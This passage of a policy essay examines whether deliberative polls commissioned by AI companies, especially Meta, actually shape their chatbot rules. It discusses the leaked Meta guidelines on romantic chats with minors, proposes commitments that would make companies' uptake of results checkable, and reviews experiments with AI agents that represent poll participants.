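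For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec, its published document on the models' intended behavior. People largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted changes based on some of the disagreements. This was not a deliberative poll, and OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on. But as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* points out, published rules give more people something concrete to examine and question. Anyone can compare the wording before and after a consultation, though checking whether the models follow it takes separate tests.

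### Meta's internal rules on romantic talk

Meta's internal rules for chatbots became public through a leak. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) described a document of more than 200 pages defining what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual," according to the full story, republished as Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

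Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He also acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta declined to provide the updated document. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025) reports that Meta later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham won a prize for their coverage of Meta, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* calls "inventive and revelatory."

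In the 2023 forum, between 73 and 78 percent of participants in each country wanted companies to train chatbots to stick to friendly companionship. Meta's rules, which allowed romantic talk even with a child, did not follow that preference. The people who approved them either did not know about it or gave it little weight. Meta did not overrule a finding about children, however, because the forum recruited only adults and its romance proposals did not mention age.

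The episode shows that the forum's findings did not reliably limit what Meta's chatbots could do. It does not prove that the forum had no influence, because nobody outside Meta knows when staff wrote the passages or whether the results ever reached them, and the forum could still have influenced notifications and memory. The findings also had to compete with other pressures. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes Reuters as reporting that in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg scolded managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Reuters attributed this to two people, and Meta did not comment.

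Meta's claim that concern for vulnerable users informed its product strategy is the hardest to reconcile with these rules, since children are an obvious example of such users. But the claim is undated, and Meta last updated the page in March 2026, seven months after the Reuters story, so it may describe a strategy Meta adopted after the story.

Reporters got the passages removed within weeks. They had the text of the rules, which the forum's participants never saw, and they could publish it.

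### Advice without a commitment

Malkin and Alnemr examine the context, purpose, remit and outcomes of each deliberative project that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Separating these is useful because a forum can have a careful design and a respected university partner and still have no outcome. Meta commissions its forums, helps set their remit and decides what to do with the results. It has not publicly committed to adopting any of them.

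These terms favor the sponsor, which pays for one event and can then tell regulators, journalists and customers that it consulted the public. It can cite participants' support for what it already planned and say nothing about requests it finds inconvenient. Participants control only their own ratings, although Meta says the forums "place more control in the hands of users."

Meta's account of the 2023 results illustrates the problem. In its list of effects, Meta highlights the "overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations but leaves out the proposal to limit chatbots to friendship, which had nearly as much support. Meta presents the list as a set of examples, so it may not have meant to mislead by the omission. On its page about the 2024 forum, Meta names no product changes but says the results suggest that the public supports "a vision for personalized AI," which was already a premise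 of the forum's guiding questions.

Defenders of the forums can reply that without them, companies would make most of these decisions with no public input. Legislatures do not vote on how long a chatbot remembers a conversation or whether an agent may pay a bill without being asked. Dai argues that decision-makers rarely listen to the public about AI, but that aggregated information can influence them. A product manager who wants an approval step may well win the argument more easily with poll results to cite. The lab also publishes results that are awkward for the sponsor, so anyone can compare the 2023 ratings with the leaked rules.

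Defenders are also right that the results should not be binding. Participants can support conflicting proposals, samples consist of volunteers, nobody can vote the participants out if their rule causes harm, and the company remains legally responsible for its product. The company can still answer the participants, however. The defense justifies holding the polls but not claiming that they give users control.

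Changing the sponsor would not solve this problem by itself. The independent citizens' assembly that Landemore proposes could set its own agenda, but companies and governments would be free to ignore it. Polls tied to legislation are easier to follow up. For example, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 poll was tied to a Colorado law, and anyone can see whether legislators later amend that law in the direction participants wanted.

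*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), whose contributors include people at Meta's AI research lab, proposes a framework of "democracy levels" that AI organizations could use internally and outsiders could use to hold them accountable. A forum would rank near the bottom of any such scale if its sponsor kept all the power to decide. Critics would find it harder to accuse the sponsor of using the public for show if it openly said that it kept this power.

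### Making uptake checkable

Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that when governments use AI to listen to the public, people should be able to trace the conclusions back to the evidence, contest them, and see a clear connection to consequential decisions. Companies that hold deliberative polls could meet a similar standard with five commitments:

1. Before the poll, the company states which decision the results will inform, what it currently plans to do, and how much support would change the plan.
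2. It promises to respond to every main proposal within a fixed time, perhaps 90 days after the results come out, and to say whether it will adopt, modify or refuse each one.
3. It publishes reasons for each refusal that are specific enough to dispute. "Approval requests would harm the user experience" is too vague. "In our tests, a third of users abandoned bookings when the agent asked twice" gives critics something to examine.
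4. It keeps a dated record of changes, with the old rule, the new rule and the finding that prompted the change.
5. It lets an outside organization test once a year whether the product follows the record.

The first commitment matters most because it is the only one that helps to show whether the poll influenced the company. If a company had planned to let agents spend up to $100 without asking, then lowered the limit to $20 after the poll, outsiders would have reason to believe that participants made a difference. Without seeing the earlier plan, they couldn't tell whether the poll had affected the limit. Companies will object that competitors could read their plans, but companies could deposit the plans with the university and publish them with their responses.

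These commitments may lead a company to choose safer questions or stop holding polls, because it would have to explain every refusal. Organizers can reduce the first risk by letting the public nominate some of the proposals, but they cannot force anyone to sponsor a poll. It would help if all the companies in an industry-wide forum made the same commitments, since none would look worse than its rivals for being more open. Each company should still respond separately, because PayPal and Microsoft, for example, build different products, and a joint statement would probably contain only what the most reluctant company accepts.

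### How long the results last

Meta says the 2023 forum can provide "lasting direction" because it dealt with values rather than particular products, and the lab calls the results "durable steers." This is plausible for a principle such as telling people they are dealing with a machine. The finding on approval will probably become outdated sooner, because it depends on how often agents make mistakes and how much experience people have with them. Someone who has watched an agent book 50 trips correctly may no longer want to have to approve the next one. A new poll could help determine whether they are right or have become careless.

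Repeating the full event every few months would be expensive, but organizers can use ordinary surveys to decide when it is needed. The Collective Intelligence Project had completed six rounds of its global survey by the time of the 2025 poll. In the sixth, 38 percent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, and the organization says this finding held steady in every round. A company could add a few questions about approval to such a survey twice a year. With simple random samples in each round, sampling error would normally produce shifts of less than about 4.4 points if each sample had 1,000 people, or about 9 points if each had 250.

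If an ordinary survey shows a shift in opinion, that is a reason to hold another deliberative poll rather than change the rule directly, because survey respondents haven't deliberated. Some changes in the product should also trigger a new poll, even if opinion looks stable. For example, if agents start negotiating prices with other companies' agents, they will be doing something that participants who approved of "final approval" did not have in mind. Every rule based on a poll should therefore have a review date and a short list of changes that would prompt an earlier review, such as a large drop in the error rate.

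### Letting AI agents deliberate between polls

AI agents that speak for people could make consultation cheap enough to repeat every week. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested such agents with 746 Americans from an online recruitment platform. For topics in AI safety, participants divided a budget among four priorities. Each participant used three methods in random order. In one, they discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In another, an agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

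Participants rated their satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10, averaging 7.6 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single model. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single model and taking part in person. That figure comes from one questionnaire. In the direct comparison between the methods, agents closed only a little over half of the gap. Participants rated representation by an agent about as fair as taking part themselves.

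Many felt their agent had represented them accurately. Others were less happy, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Four in five were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system. Participants were evenly split when comparing agents with a discussion among humans, but the experiment had not included one. People with more experience of AI and more positive attitudes toward it were more satisfied with all three methods, so a company that relied on agents might hear even more from enthusiasts than it does now.

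In almost 6,000 further deliberations with simulated people, agents that spoke later had more influence on the final budget, as did agents built on Claude Opus 5, while agents built on Mistral Large had less. If participants brought their own agents, those whose agents used a more influential model would have more say. The agents also agreed too easily. When asked to write policies on groups of AI agents instead of dividing a budget, they ended every discussion at the earliest possible round. Representatives that settle so quickly would hide the disagreement that a deliberative poll is meant to record.

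Another question is whose opinion an agent expresses after the discussion. Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part and by 13.9 when an agent spoke for them, so reading the agents' discussion affected people. If nobody reads it, the agent has only the views its owner gave in the interview and must predict how a new argument would have affected the owner. *Habermolt*, by Low, Duys and colleagues, describes the design and alignment challenges of such delegation as poorly understood.

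The lab could test these guesses at its next poll. It could interview each participant beforehand, have an agent deliberate on their behalf, and compare the agent's predicted ratings with those the person gives after the real event. If the agents predict well, a company could use them between polls to sort through dozens of small questions, such as whether approval should apply to gift cards, and send the contested ones to people. If their predictions mostly repeat each person's first answers, the agents add little to the survey the person has already filled in.
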